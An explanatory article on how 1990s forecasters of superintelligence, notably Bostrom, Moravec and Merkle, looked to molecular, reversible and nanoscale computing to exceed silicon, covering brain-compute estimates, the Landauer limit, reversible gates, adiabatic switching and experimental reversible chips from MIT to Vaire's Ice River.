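# Molecular, reversible and nanoscale computing in 1990s forecasts of superintelligence

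## Why forecasters in the 1990s looked beyond silicon

Molecular, reversible and nanoscale computing are proposals for building computers from something other than the silicon transistors in almost all present chips, or for running them differently. Molecular computing would use single molecules, or small groups of them, as switches, wires or moving parts. Reversible computing would arrange the steps of a calculation so that one can always work back from the outputs to the inputs, which in principle lets a machine run on very little energy. Nanoscale computing is a broader term that covers any computing device with parts a few nanometres (billionths of a metre) across.

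From 1986 to about 2000, these proposals appeared repeatedly in forecasts of machine intelligence. Forecasters estimated how many elementary operations (ops) a human brain performs each second, compared that number with the speed of the best computers, and calculated when computers would catch up. They expected silicon to close part of the gap. To close the rest, several looked to hardware that had been proposed but not built, and some calculated that a cubic centimetre of it could be a million times as fast as a brain.

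A small circle of people developed these ideas. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, argued for building machines atom by atom in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, and later designed a computer made of sliding molecular rods. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, worked on the same kind of machines and on low-energy logic. Michael Frank began studying reversible computing in a nanotechnology class that Drexler taught at Stanford in 1988, and continued at MIT. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power, and others used his figure. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the London School of Economics, used it to forecast when superintelligence might arrive, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought similar projections to a wide audience.

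### How much computing a brain does

Bostrom's forecast is the easiest of these to follow step by step. He had a version ready in December 1997 and published the revised text as *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. It could run on a digital computer, cultured brain tissue or anything else. Companies and the scientific community did not qualify because he did not regard them as intellects.

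Bostrom estimated that matching one human brain would take hardware capable of between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. He rounded the upper figure down from 2.5 × 10^17, which is the product of 10^11 neurons, 5,000 synapses per neuron (the junctions through which nerve cells signal to one another), 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. The lower figure comes from Moravec, who worked out how much computing a robot-vision program needs to do the job of the retina and scaled that up to the whole brain.

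An "op" means a bit arriving at a synapse at the top of this range, and one instruction in a well-written program at the bottom. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that the retina makes a million detections of edges or motion ten times a second, and that a program needs about 100 instructions for each, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions a second. He then multiplied by 100,000, the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's, to get 10^14 for the whole brain. Scaling by size is questionable. On Moravec's own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons would have given 10^12, which the fastest computer of 1997 already exceeded.

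Other estimates were broadly similar. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, tried counting synapses, scaling up from the retina, and dividing the brain's usable power of about 10 watts by the energy a nerve impulse uses. His estimate was 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second. Kurzweil, in Edge's *The Singularity*, used 2 × 10^16. Much later, Joseph Carlsmith studied the question for the funder Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts, and judged it more likely than not that 10^15 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps on decimal numbers) per second would be enough. Bostrom's range has held up reasonably well, though it spans a factor of a thousand, which makes agreement easy, and several of these estimates rely on the same few facts about neurons.

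### From doublings to dates

To turn an estimate of the brain's computing power into a date, the forecasters used Moore's law, though they used the name loosely. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore noted in 1965 that the density of circuits on a microchip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. Bostrom applied the law to processor speed. In a note, he proposed using the name for computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar instead, because power might someday grow by means other than smaller transistors. He also conceded in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000) that the law is "merely an observed regularity" and could fail at any time.

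In 1997 he considered two doubling times for computing power, the usual 18 months and the 12 months that the latest data seemed to show. He started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second.

| Target (ops) | Doublings needed | Date at 12 months each | Date at 18 months each | Bostrom's dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6.1 | start of 2004 | start of 2007 | 2004 to 2008 |
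| 10^17 | 16.0 | end of 2013 | end of 2021 | 2015 to 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 (unrounded) | 17.3 | spring 2015 | end of 2023 | |

Bostrom did not show his calculations. His dates for the upper figure are a year or two later than sixteen doublings would give, but they closely fit the unrounded product, so perhaps he used that product.

These dates are for the most powerful computer in the world. Bostrom thought that AI researchers might have to wait up to another ten years for a comparable machine. Moravec doubted that anyone would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when there were already so many people. He looked instead to when computing power equal to a brain's would cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

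If computing power keeps doubling, even a large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power changes the forecast date relatively little. The factor of 1,000 between Bostrom's two figures equals ten doublings, or ten to fifteen years. However, the forecast fails if the doubling stops too early.

### Where silicon would give out

Bostrom expected the silicon technology of his day to reach its physical limit in about 2007, though silicon in fact went on improving well past that year. He did not think growth in computing power would stop at that limit. Relays had given way to vacuum tubes, tubes to transistors, and single transistors to integrated circuits, and he saw no reason why flat silicon wafers should be the last step. The chip industry was already working on most of his candidates for the next one: extreme ultraviolet light or x-rays for finer lithography (the photographic process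 that prints circuits onto a wafer), stacked layers, gallium arsenide in place of silicon, and many processors side by side. He mentioned molecular nanotechnology only in a footnote, together with quantum computing, as something to consider in the longer term.

On this basis he trusted Moore's law for some fifteen years, to about 2012. He said anyone predicting beyond that would have to "look directly at what is physically feasible". He acknowledged that a feasibility study can show what people could build if they wanted to, but not when they would build it.

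Doubling from 1.5 × 10^12 ops gives about 1.5 × 10^14 by the end of 2007 at the slower pace and 1.5 × 10^15 at the faster one. By the end of 2012 it gives 1.5 × 10^15 or 5 × 10^16. Silicon could therefore reach the lower brain figure but not the upper one, even if the trend held for the full fifteen years. The lower figure also assumed that programmers would know how to replace groups of a thousand neurons with something that took much less computation, and Bostrom granted that they might learn this only after somebody had already built a human-level AI. A project that had to simulate each neuron individually needed 10^17 ops, and so needed hardware that the trend alone could not guarantee.

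Other forecasts gave different dates for the limits of conventional chips. Merkle wrote in MIT Technology Review that lithography would have to be replaced in "a decade or so" if computers were to keep improving at the same pace (*It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World*, 1997). Kurzweil's 1999 book, as summarised by The New York Review of Books, predicted that silicon would reach its physical limits around 2020 and that another technology would take over at once. Some people outside futurism shared the concern. Mark Reed, who chaired electrical engineering at Yale, wrote in *The Promise of Molecular Computing* (2000) that conventional chips were fast approaching their limits because insulating layers had become extremely thin, the few impurity atoms that make a transistor work varied randomly, and lithography grew harder and more expensive with each step.

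Moravec, the forecaster with the most faith in the chip industry, took such warnings less seriously. He recalled that in the mid-1970s, experienced engineers who had perfected the established process wrote many articles explaining why chips with details 3 micrometres across could not shrink much further. Research laboratories already had solutions, and progress then sped up. He expected the same to happen again. He thought the industry would replace the conventional transistor with single-electron transistors and quantum dots, which exploit the wave behaviour of electrons that spoils ordinary transistors at small sizes, and later with switches made of single molecules.

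### Building with single atoms

Molecular nanotechnology was the most radical of the proposed successors to silicon. Bostrom defined it in 2000 as the anticipated ability to manufacture a wide range of large objects, including computers, with atomic precision. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, a later edition of his 1986 book, Drexler calls the whole tradition from flint tools to silicon chips "bulk technology" because it handles atoms in large groups. Molecular technology, which he also calls nanotechnology, would handle them one by one.

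The difference matters for computing because switches can get very small. Merkle pointed out in 1997 that designs already existed for logic elements of fewer than 1,000 atoms. Every atom in a device that size has to be in exactly the right place, and a factory that sprays chemicals over a wafer cannot position individual atoms.

An assembler is a proposed molecular machine that builds other structures by holding reactive molecules in position under the control of a program. Merkle imagined a robot arm about 100 nanometres long, made of a few million atoms, working on a piece of diamond. One tool at its tip would pull two neighbouring hydrogen atoms off the surface, leaving two unsatisfied chemical bonds. A second tool would bring up a pair of carbon atoms, which would bond there. By repeating such steps, the arm would build up a solid part to plan.

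Writers disagreed somewhat about what "assembler" means. Merkle's assembler could also copy itself, and his economic case depended on this ability. He argued that a potato is full of intricate molecular machinery but costs next to nothing because potatoes make more potatoes. The Nanotechnology Now glossary requires only that the machine can be programmed to build virtually any molecular structure from simpler building blocks. Even that definition is broader than Drexler's claim. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle cite his statement that assemblers would not be able to build everything that could exist.

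### Heat, and the price of erasing a bit

Packing switches more tightly concentrates the heat they produce. Merkle (1993), in *Reversible electronic logic using switches*, warned that heat would limit the density and speed of computers unless each logic operation used far less energy. Based on trends at the time, he expected a thermodynamic limit to become significant within one to two decades.

The natural unit of energy here is kT, the scale of random thermal motion, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 K, a warm room, kT is 4.1 × 10^-21 joules, or 4.1 zeptojoules (zJ). A memory has to hold its state despite thermal motion of this size. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, built a one-bit memory from a glass bead in water that could sit in either of two laser traps. The bead hopped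 between the traps by itself in about ten seconds when the energy barrier between them was 2.2 kT, and in about 3,000 seconds when the barrier was more than 8 kT.

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, or 2.9 zJ at 300 K, a minimum known as the Landauer limit. A memory that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, where entropy measures how widely a system is spread over its possible states. Resetting the memory to 0, by a procedure that works whichever value it held, reduces its entropy to zero. Total entropy cannot fall under the second law of thermodynamics, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2 of entropy, which at temperature T means absorbing at least kT ln 2 of heat. The limit also applies to ordinary logic, since most gates merge states. For example, an AND gate that outputs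 0 could have had any of three pairs of inputs.

Experiments have confirmed the limit. Bérut and colleagues found that the average heat released by an erasure settled at kT ln 2 as they slowed the process. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) reports the same result, within experimental error, for bits stored in tiny magnets.

One objection to the principle, reviewed in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), is that an operation can merge logical states and still be thermodynamically reversible, so an engineer could in principle recover the work. Frank (2019), in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle*, accepts this for a purely random bit, which is already entropy, so moving it into the surroundings need not add any. But a computer mostly discards bits that it has calculated from other bits, and those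 are correlated with the data still in the machine. Once such a bit is lost to thermal motion, nobody can recover the correlation and total entropy has permanently increased, so the limit still holds for ordinary computing.

The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is tiny at room temperature. By Merkle's 1989 estimate, a nerve impulse uses 5 × 10^-15 joules to travel one millimetre, about 1.7 million times as much. A machine that ran at Bostrom's 10^17 operations a second and erased one bit in each would give off only 0.3 milliwatts at the limit. But a million such machines packed into a cubic centimetre would erase 10^23 bits a second and give off 290 watts. *Design and Simulation of Reversible Molecular Mechanical Logic Gates and Circuits* (Seet, 2022) cites an estimate that ordinary transistors need at least about 100 kT to switch, which comes to 41 kilowatts at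 the same rate. To get below 290 watts at room temperature, a designer has to stop erasing bits.

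## How reversible computing avoids the energy cost of erasing bits

An AND gate loses information whenever it outputs 0, because three different pairs of inputs give that result. If all four input pairs are equally likely, two bits of information go in and on average only 0.81 bits come out. The gate discards the other 1.19 bits, which by the Landauer limit releases at least 3.4 zJ of heat at room temperature. Bennett and Landauer (1985), in *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation*, observed that any gate with more inputs than outputs discards information.

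A designer can make a gate reversible by giving it extra outputs, and the number needed depends on the gate. An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, and Seet notes that passing one input through alongside the result is enough to recover the other. An AND gate has to pass both inputs through, because if one input is 0, the result is 0 whatever the other input is.

The Toffoli gate, named after Tommaso Toffoli of MIT, has three inputs (A, B and C) and three outputs. It passes A and B through unchanged and flips C if A and B are both 1. The Fredkin gate, named after his colleague Edward Fredkin, passes A through unchanged and swaps B and C if A is 1.

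| Input (ABC) | Toffoli output | Fredkin output |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 001 | 001 |
| 010 | 010 | 010 |
| 011 | 011 | 011 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 101 | 101 | 110 |
| 110 | 111 | 101 |
| 111 | 110 | 111 |

Each output column contains all eight patterns once, so the output determines the input. Applying the same gate twice also restores the input. For example, a Toffoli gate turns 110 into 111, and a second Toffoli gate turns 111 back into 110.

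Either one works as an AND gate when C is set to 0, because the third output is then 1 only if A and B are both 1. Fredkin showed that his gate, with some inputs preset, can do the work of any logic device in a computer. It also outputs as many 1s as it receives, which is convenient for hardware that represents a 1 by a physical object such as a ball or a packet of electrons.

### Compute, copy, uncompute

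Over a long calculation, the extra outputs accumulate as unwanted bits, known as garbage bits, and erasing them would use the energy that the reversible gates had saved. Landauer had considered a computer that kept everything, but according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?*, he decided that the idea was a dead end because the records would soon fill the memory.

In *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973), his IBM colleague Charles Bennett proposed running the calculation forwards, copying the answer into blank memory, and then running the calculation backwards. The backward run, or uncomputing, returns every garbage bit to the known value it started with, so nothing needs erasing.

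Suppose the task is to find out whether three bits a, b and c are all 1. The circuit has two scratch bits, s and t, and an answer bit, r, all set to 0 at the start. If a, b and c are all 1, the calculation goes like this:

| Step | Gate | s | t | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute a AND b | Toffoli on a, b, s | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute s AND c | Toffoli on s, c, t | 1 | 1 | 0 |
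| Copy the answer | flip r if t is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncompute t | Toffoli on s, c, t | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uncompute s | Toffoli on a, b, s | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The scratch bits end at 0 whatever the inputs were, so the next calculation can reuse them. Copying is reversible because r started at a known value. A designer could save two steps here by treating t as the answer and uncomputing only s, but Bennett's routine works for any circuit without needing such shortcuts.

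Reusing r later requires an erasure, but Freitas (1999) explains in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* that the energy released depends on the length of the answer rather than the length of the calculation. At room temperature, a calculation that erased one bit at each of 10^12 steps would release at least 2.9 nanojoules. If it uncomputed everything except a 64-bit answer, erasing that answer would release as little as 180 zeptojoules, about 16 billion times less.

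### What uncomputing costs

Bennett's 1973 method roughly doubles the running time, which is tolerable, but it needs enough memory to record every step. Frank and Knight point out in *Ultimate Theoretical Models of Nanocomputers* (1997) that a calculation of n steps then needs a volume of hardware proportional to n. The amount of computing per unit of volume falls by the same factor.

In 1989 Bennett published a version that uses less memory but takes more time. It divides the calculation into segments and saves the machine's state at the end of each. To complete two segments and keep only the final state, the machine runs the first segment, runs the second, and then runs the first backwards to clear the state saved in between. Two segments therefore take three runs. The method then treats each pair of segments as one longer segment and repeats the procedure. Each time the length of the calculation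 doubles, the running time triples, but the machine has to store only one more state.

The running time therefore grows as n^1.58, where 1.58 is the base-2 logarithm of 3. Frank and Knight calculated the effect on a processor that executes 100 million instructions a second, or 6 × 10^9 a minute. Raising that second number to the power 1.58 gives about 3 × 10^15 instructions, which would take the same processor about a year. Other ways of dividing up the calculation bring the exponent arbitrarily close to 1, but the memory needed then grows exponentially.

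Another method needs no extra memory but takes exponentially longer in the worst case. Frank and Ammer, in *Separations of reversible and irreversible space-time complexity classes*, conjectured that no general method can avoid both the extra memory and the extra time. They proved this for machines with an added operation that the method must treat as a black box, and also, without the black box, for a case in which the input is read-only.

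These penalties apply to ordinary programs converted automatically. A programmer can sometimes avoid them by writing a reversible program from the start. Frank's group wrote one that simulates the quantum wave of an electron and ran it on a simulated reversible processor. Each step took the same time and no garbage data accumulated, because the simulated physics is reversible. For other problems, Frank and Knight did not know whether reversible hardware would be faster at large scales. They warned that a reversible operation is generally less useful than an ordinary one, which matters for forecasts that count raw operations.

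### Why a reversible gate can still waste energy

A machine that erases nothing can still lose energy in other ways. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input is always recoverable, but Seet notes that a NOT gate made from ordinary CMOS transistors wastes its switching energy. An abacus loses energy to friction. Bennett and Landauer explain that friction keeps the beads from drifting under random thermal motion, but it exerts a minimum force however slowly the beads move.

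In ordinary chips, much of the energy loss comes from charging and discharging points in the circuit. Younis (1994) calculates this loss in *Asymptotically Zero Energy Computing Using Split-Level Charge Recovery Logic*. Each point behaves like a capacitor with capacitance C. To set it to 1, the chip connects it through a transistor to a supply at voltage V. A charge of CV flows, so the supply delivers CV² of energy, but the capacitor stores only CV²/2. The other half becomes heat in the transistor. Lowering the transistor's resistance would not reduce this heat, because a larger current would flow for a shorter time. When the chip later connects the point to ground, the stored half becomes heat too.

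The transistor wastes energy because there is a large voltage across it while charge is flowing. Suppose instead that the supply starts at zero and rises slowly over a time t, so that the capacitor keeps up with it. The current is then about CV/t throughout. The heat equals the current squared, times the resistance, times the duration:

E = (CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV²

This method is called adiabatic switching. The formula holds when t is much longer than RC, the time scale on which the capacitor would charge if the chip connected it to the supply abruptly. For a good chip of the time, Frank and Knight give a resistance of 10,000 ohms, a capacitance of 6 × 10^-14 farads and a supply voltage of 1 volt, so RC is 0.6 nanoseconds. Abrupt charging wastes 3 × 10^-14 joules, while a ramp lasting 60 nanoseconds wastes 6 × 10^-16 joules, fifty times less.

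Slow charging requires reversible logic. Before the circuit connects a point to the ramp, it has to bring the ramp to the point's existing voltage. Otherwise charge flows suddenly between them and the energy saving is lost. The circuit therefore needs a record of the point's old value, which irreversible logic may have discarded. Younis solved this by having later stages of the circuit recompute the earlier values, which is possible only if each stage is reversible.

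Some engineers tried to save energy with diodes, which let current through in only one direction. But charge drops through a fixed voltage when it crosses a diode, so it loses energy however slowly it flows. Younis calculated that such circuits could usually reduce energy loss by no more than a factor of ten.

### Two slow chips for one fast one

Because the loss is proportional to 1/t, an adiabatic chip running at half speed uses half as much energy per operation. It also performs half as many operations per second, so its power falls to a quarter. Merkle gives the same figures in *Reversible charge transfer and logic utilizing them*, a patent filed in 1992. Two of these chips match the original throughput at half the original power, and ten chips at a tenth of the speed match it at a tenth of the power. Slowing an ordinary chip doesn't reduce its energy per operation unless the designer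 also lowers the voltage.

Saving energy this way requires more hardware and does not speed up a calculation whose steps must run in sequence. Reversible computing suits work that many processors can share, and Quanta Magazine describes AI as the most promising application for this reason. It adds that slow chips might need so little cooling that engineers could pack them closer together.

### Designs from 1982 to 1996

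Researchers also proposed devices that would lose far less energy than an adiabatic silicon circuit at the same speed. In 1982 Konstantin Likharev described the parametric quantron, a superconducting ring containing a Josephson junction (a weak link that a superconducting current can cross). The direction of the magnetic flux through the ring represents a bit. A control signal gradually changes the ring from having one stable state to having two, and a weak influence from a neighbouring ring determines which of the two it enters. Because the change is gradual, the ring never drops suddenly to a lower energy.

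Merkle's patent uses packets of about 100 electrons held in "buckets", which are regions of semiconductor where a positive voltage traps them. A packet moves from a source bucket to a destination bucket only if a third, controlling bucket is empty. To move the packet, the device first makes both the source and the destination repel electrons, which spreads the packet out, and then slowly makes the destination attract them. If the destination were already attracting electrons when the source released them, they would fall towards it and lose energy as heat.

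Merkle and Drexler went further in their 1996 paper *Helical Logic*, in which a single electron switches another. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* describes electrons confined to helical paths. A rotating electric field carries them along, much as an Archimedes screw lifts water. Where a path forks, an electron on a neighbouring helix repels the arriving one and so determines which branch it takes.

Frank and Knight collected energy figures for all three designs. The last column below multiplies each figure by the ratio of room temperature to the device's temperature, because a refrigerator needs energy to move heat from a cold device to a warmer room.

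| Design | Heat per operation | Time per operation | Temperature | Least heat released at 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric quantron | 0.001 zJ | 1 ns | 4 K | 0.075 zJ |
| Merkle's charge packets | 3 zJ | 1 ns | 300 K | 3 zJ |
| Helical logic | 0.000001 zJ | 0.1 ns | 1 K | 0.0003 zJ |

These figures are calculated, not measured. In the patent, Merkle gave a figure of about 1 zJ for charge packets and admitted that his classical model was doubtful for such small devices. The low temperatures also make some designs look better than they are. Freitas put helical logic at about 10^-7 kT per operation, which is roughly right if T is room temperature, but the device would run at 1 K, where the figure is about 7 × 10^-5 kT. Merkle (1989) had already warned, in the online post *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10^-24 joules*, that the quantron's apparent advantage over Drexler's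 rod logic would largely disappear if both ran at the same speed and temperature.

A designer also has to arrange the devices so that the circuit can uncompute. Freitas describes one such arrangement, the retractile cascade, for which J. S. Hall published circuit diagrams. Each level of logic switches in turn and holds its result while the next level uses it. After the circuit has copied the final answer, the levels switch back in reverse order. Freitas cites an estimate that conventional designs erase between 0.1 and 1 bit per gate in each cycle, while a retractile computer might average less than 0.0001. However, the inputs have to stay in place until the whole cascade has run forwards and back, and each level needs its own timing signal.

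### Why large machines favour reversible logic

Frank and Knight argued in a paper presented at a nanotechnology conference in November 1997 that the advantage of reversible computing grows with the size of the machine. Heat can leave a computer only through its surface. If every operation releases a fixed amount of heat, the number of operations per second cannot grow faster than the surface area, or d² for a machine of width d. Beyond a certain thickness, adding layers of irreversible logic does not make the machine faster.

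A reversible machine can use its whole volume if each device runs more slowly as the machine grows. In a machine of width d, the number of devices grows as d³. If each device operates f times a second and each operation loses energy in proportion to f, the total heat grows as d³f². The surface can remove heat only in proportion to d², so f has to fall as 1/√d. The total rate of operations, d³ × f, therefore grows as d^2.5. A machine 100 times as wide could perform 100,000 times as many operations per second, compared with 10,000 times for irreversible logic, although each device would run at a tenth of the speed.

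The paper then estimates how thick a reversible machine would have to be to match an ordinary one. With the silicon and cooling of 1997, it would need to be 0.21 millimetres thick, or about 200 layers of circuitry. The paper calls this "quite reasonable" and suggests that such a machine could have commercial value. But ordinary chips of the time had only one layer of transistors. By the paper's formula, the number of layers also grows as the square of the desired speed, so a reversible machine ten times as fast as an ordinary one would need about 20,000 layers, or 2 centimetres.

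Frank and Knight also compared reversible machines with the best irreversible machine that physics allows, which would lose only the Landauer minimum and have an extremely efficient hypothetical cooling system. Merkle's charge packets would overtake it once the machines were 1.2 millimetres thick, and rod logic at 2.8 micrometres. Reversible silicon would have to be four times as thick as the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and Frank and Knight noted that a machine that large would collapse under its own gravity. Their argument gave forecasters who already expected molecular hardware a strong reason to make it reversible, but a much weaker reason to build reversible silicon.

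The case for reversible computing also depends on keeping the machine compact. Frank and Knight considered simulating a block of material divided into N × N × N cells, where each cell affects its neighbours. If the computer's width can grow at most in proportion to N, the time per step grows as N for irreversible logic and √N for reversible logic. For N = 1,000, that makes the reversible machine about 32 times as fast, ignoring constant factors. If engineers can spread the processors out, the times grow as N^(1/3) and N^(1/4), and the advantage at N = 1,000 shrinks to less than a factor of two. Frank and Knight called this "not so impressive". For independent tasks, such as searching different parts of a list, the processors can be as far apart as necessary and the advantage disappears.

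### How small is "negligible"?

A real reversible computer loses a definite amount of energy at any given speed. Bennett and Landauer wrote that a computation requires no minimum amount of energy, though the computer might have to take a long time over it. In 2022 the researcher Hannah Earley calculated how the heat from a reversible computer depends on its speed and, according to Quanta Magazine, found that such a computer always has to emit some heat.

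One natural example is RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. It moves along the DNA strand one unit at a time, sometimes backwards. The chemical energy lost per unit of net progress is kT times the natural logarithm of the ratio of forward to backward steps. If the enzyme takes eleven steps forward for every ten back, it loses only about 0.1 kT per unit of net progress, but it needs 21 steps to advance one unit. The loss approaches zero only as the enzyme's net speed approaches zero.

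In the hypothetical cubic centimetre that performs 10^23 operations a second, erasing one bit per operation would release 290 watts. If each operation needed just one use of a reversible device, Merkle's charge packets running at a billion operations a second would release 300 watts, which is no improvement. At a hundredth of that speed they would release 3 watts. The machine would then need 10^16 devices, which at Frank and Knight's estimate of 10 nanometres across would occupy only a hundredth of the cubic centimetre, not counting wires. Helical logic would release about 0.03 watts, including ideal refrigeration, an amount that could fairly be called "negligible" if anyone could build the machine.

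By Frank and Knight's figures, a reversible silicon gate of 1997 would have to slow to about 170 operations a second to lose as little energy as the Landauer limit. With gates that slow, performing 10^23 operations a second would take a cube of silicon nearly 40 metres on each side.

### Leakage, errors and extra hardware

Silicon could not run that slowly because a small current leaks through transistors even when they are switched off, so a longer operation loses more energy to leakage. The total loss per operation is roughly A/t + Pt, where t is the operation's duration, A/t is the adiabatic loss and P is the leakage power. This total is lowest when the two terms are equal. With the 1997 chip figures above and an assumed leakage of one picowatt, the minimum is about 1.2 × 10^-17 joules, for a ramp lasting 6 microseconds. That is 1/2,500 of the loss from abrupt charging, but still about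 4,000 times the Landauer limit.

Younis replied that engineers could reduce leakage by cooling the chip or building it on an insulating layer. They could also raise the voltage at which transistors turn on, but this increases the resistance and so the adiabatic loss. Merkle's charge packets would also need restoring occasionally. He proposed using the old packet to create a new one reversibly and then using the new one to remove the old, which would take little energy if the machine did it rarely.

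A more basic difficulty is that correcting errors erases information. Fredkin and Toffoli imagined a computer made of frictionless billiard balls, whose collisions would act as logic gates. Bennett and Landauer calculated that thermal motion alone would spoil its results after a few dozen collisions. A mechanism could push stray balls back onto their paths, but this would erase the information about how far they had strayed, so it would have to release heat.

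The minimum energy needed to correct errors depends on how much information the errors contain. If one operation in a million flips a bit at random, describing the errors takes only about 0.00002 bits per operation, so correcting them at room temperature could in principle take as little as 0.00006 zJ per operation. A designer can also prevent most errors. Bennett and Landauer describe an imaginary clockwork computer whose loose parts sit in grooves, so that thermal motion can shake them but cannot move them onto the wrong path. Unlike the billiard-ball computer, it cannot compute at speed without friction, and it still assumes perfectly rigid parts.

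Reversible circuits need extra hardware too. Younis's best design uses twice as many transistors as ordinary CMOS, before counting the chips needed to make up for slower operation. It also needs a power supply that produces slow voltage ramps and recovers the energy the circuit returns. Younis warned that a simple ramp generator can waste much more energy than the logic saves. He proposed using inductors, coils that store energy in a magnetic field and return it.

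To address the cost of converting software, Merkle proposed doing it gradually. A processor could include both reversible and irreversible instructions, and compilers, which translate human-written code into machine instructions, could use the reversible ones wherever possible. Each erasure a compiler avoided would save some energy, even if the rest of the program remained irreversible.

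## What reversible chips have achieved

### The MIT chips

Tom Knight's group at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory made several reversible chips in the 1990s. Younis tested his adiabatic circuits on a chip called SCRL-1, and other students then used the same kind of circuit to build whole computers. The best known are FlatTop, which computes by simulating colliding billiard balls, and Pendulum, a processor that can run its programs backwards.

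FlatTop uses a grid version of Fredkin and Toffoli's billiard-ball computer. A cell with a ball in it holds a 1, and an empty cell holds a 0. The chip divides the grid into blocks of four cells and applies the same rule to each block. A lone ball moves to the opposite corner, two balls at opposite corners move to the other two corners, and any other pattern stays as it is. The chip then shifts the blocks by one cell diagonally and applies the rule again. No two patterns lead to the same result, so the computation can also run backwards. Because the balls are voltages, thermal motion cannot gradually push them off course.

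According to the group's web page *Flattop*, a large enough array of these chips could perform any computation, with about 2,000 times the energy efficiency of an equivalent ordinary chip. The group calculated that figure while the chip was still being fabricated, and achieving it would have required very slow operation. With Frank and Knight's figures for a good chip of the time, each voltage ramp would have to last 2.4 microseconds, which allows at most about 400,000 steps a second. Desktop computers in 1998 ran at several hundred million cycles a second.

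The chip more or less worked, though Knight told the New York Times that "it would be a lie to say it's bug free" (Johnson, *A Radical Computer Learns to Think in Reverse*, 1999). The chip was about as complex as the 8080 used in the first personal computers, but less powerful.

Carlin Vieri designed Pendulum to be more like a normal processor. A Pendulum program can add one number to another, because subtracting it again restores the original, but it cannot overwrite a number. When the program jumps to a different instruction, the processor has to keep enough information to reverse the jump. The designers concentrated on the architecture and assumed that somebody would develop a power supply able to recycle the energy. The MIT group therefore showed that a complete reversible computer would fit in ordinary silicon, but not how much energy it would save after losses in the power supply.

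Chip companies had little reason to adopt the technique. Knight himself told Johnson that "dumping the energy onto the floor" was probably the best approach for the time being. Ordinary chips wasted far more than the Landauer limit, and Johnson expected engineers to spend at least another decade reducing that waste. Smaller transistors were already reducing it and making chips faster, whereas adiabatic switching made them slower.

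Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, counts about a dozen research programmes that have made adiabatic silicon test chips. In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026), he writes that many of the chips performed as expected but that none of the programmes reached a commercially useful scale. One experiment used tiny thermocouples to measure the heat from an adiabatic shift register, a circuit that passes bits along a line. The register gave off up to 82 percent less heat in its reversible mode than in its irreversible mode, but it was a very simple circuit and the figure excludes losses in the power supply.

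### Frank's projection for mid-century

Michael Frank, who had worked on FlatTop as a student, projected in *Nanocomputer Systems Engineering* (2003) that by mid-century, if not earlier, reversible nanocomputers would be "thousands of times more cost-effective" than ordinary computers of the same date for most kinds of demanding general-purpose work.

Frank's argument depended on the claim that ordinary logic would stop improving. He extended the chip industry's 1999 roadmap and found that the energy needed to switch the smallest transistors would reach the Landauer limit soon after 2035. After that, a machine that erased a bit in each operation could not become more efficient. Devices would also stop shrinking, because ordinary matter can store only a few bits per atom. Clock speeds would level off too, because temperature limits how fast a system can change state. Frank put the limit for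 binary logic at room temperature at about 8.7 trillion updates a second.

The only remaining way to speed up a computer would be to add more devices in three dimensions. Frank and Knight had already argued that reversible logic has an advantage there because of heat. Reversible computers could therefore keep improving after ordinary ones had stopped.

Ordinary silicon does not seem on course to reach that limit by 2035. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, puts the energy of CMOS switching at about a million times the Landauer limit. The comparison with Frank's trend is imperfect, because he considered the smallest transistors in isolation and a working circuit must also charge its wires. Still, Frank's projection for 2050 now looks optimistic. If ordinary logic has not reached its limit by then, any advantage of reversible computers will have to come from the energy they recover from switching.

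### Ice River

Frank now works on that problem at Vaire Computing, a London company that Rodolfo Rosini and Hannah Earley founded in 2021. In August 2025 Vaire tested a chip called Ice River. In Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, Frank describes it as the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board power supply that swings like a pendulum. He says neither one alone can recover a meaningful amount of energy.

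The power supply is a resonator, which in its simplest form is a coil connected to a capacitor. Energy passes back and forth between the coil's magnetic field and the charge on the capacitor. In an adiabatic chip, the logic circuits act as the capacitor. As the voltage rises, current from the coil charges the points in the circuit that should become 1. As the voltage falls, the charge flows back through the coil, which stores the energy in its magnetic field for the next cycle. Some energy turns into heat on each pass, so a driver has to replace it.

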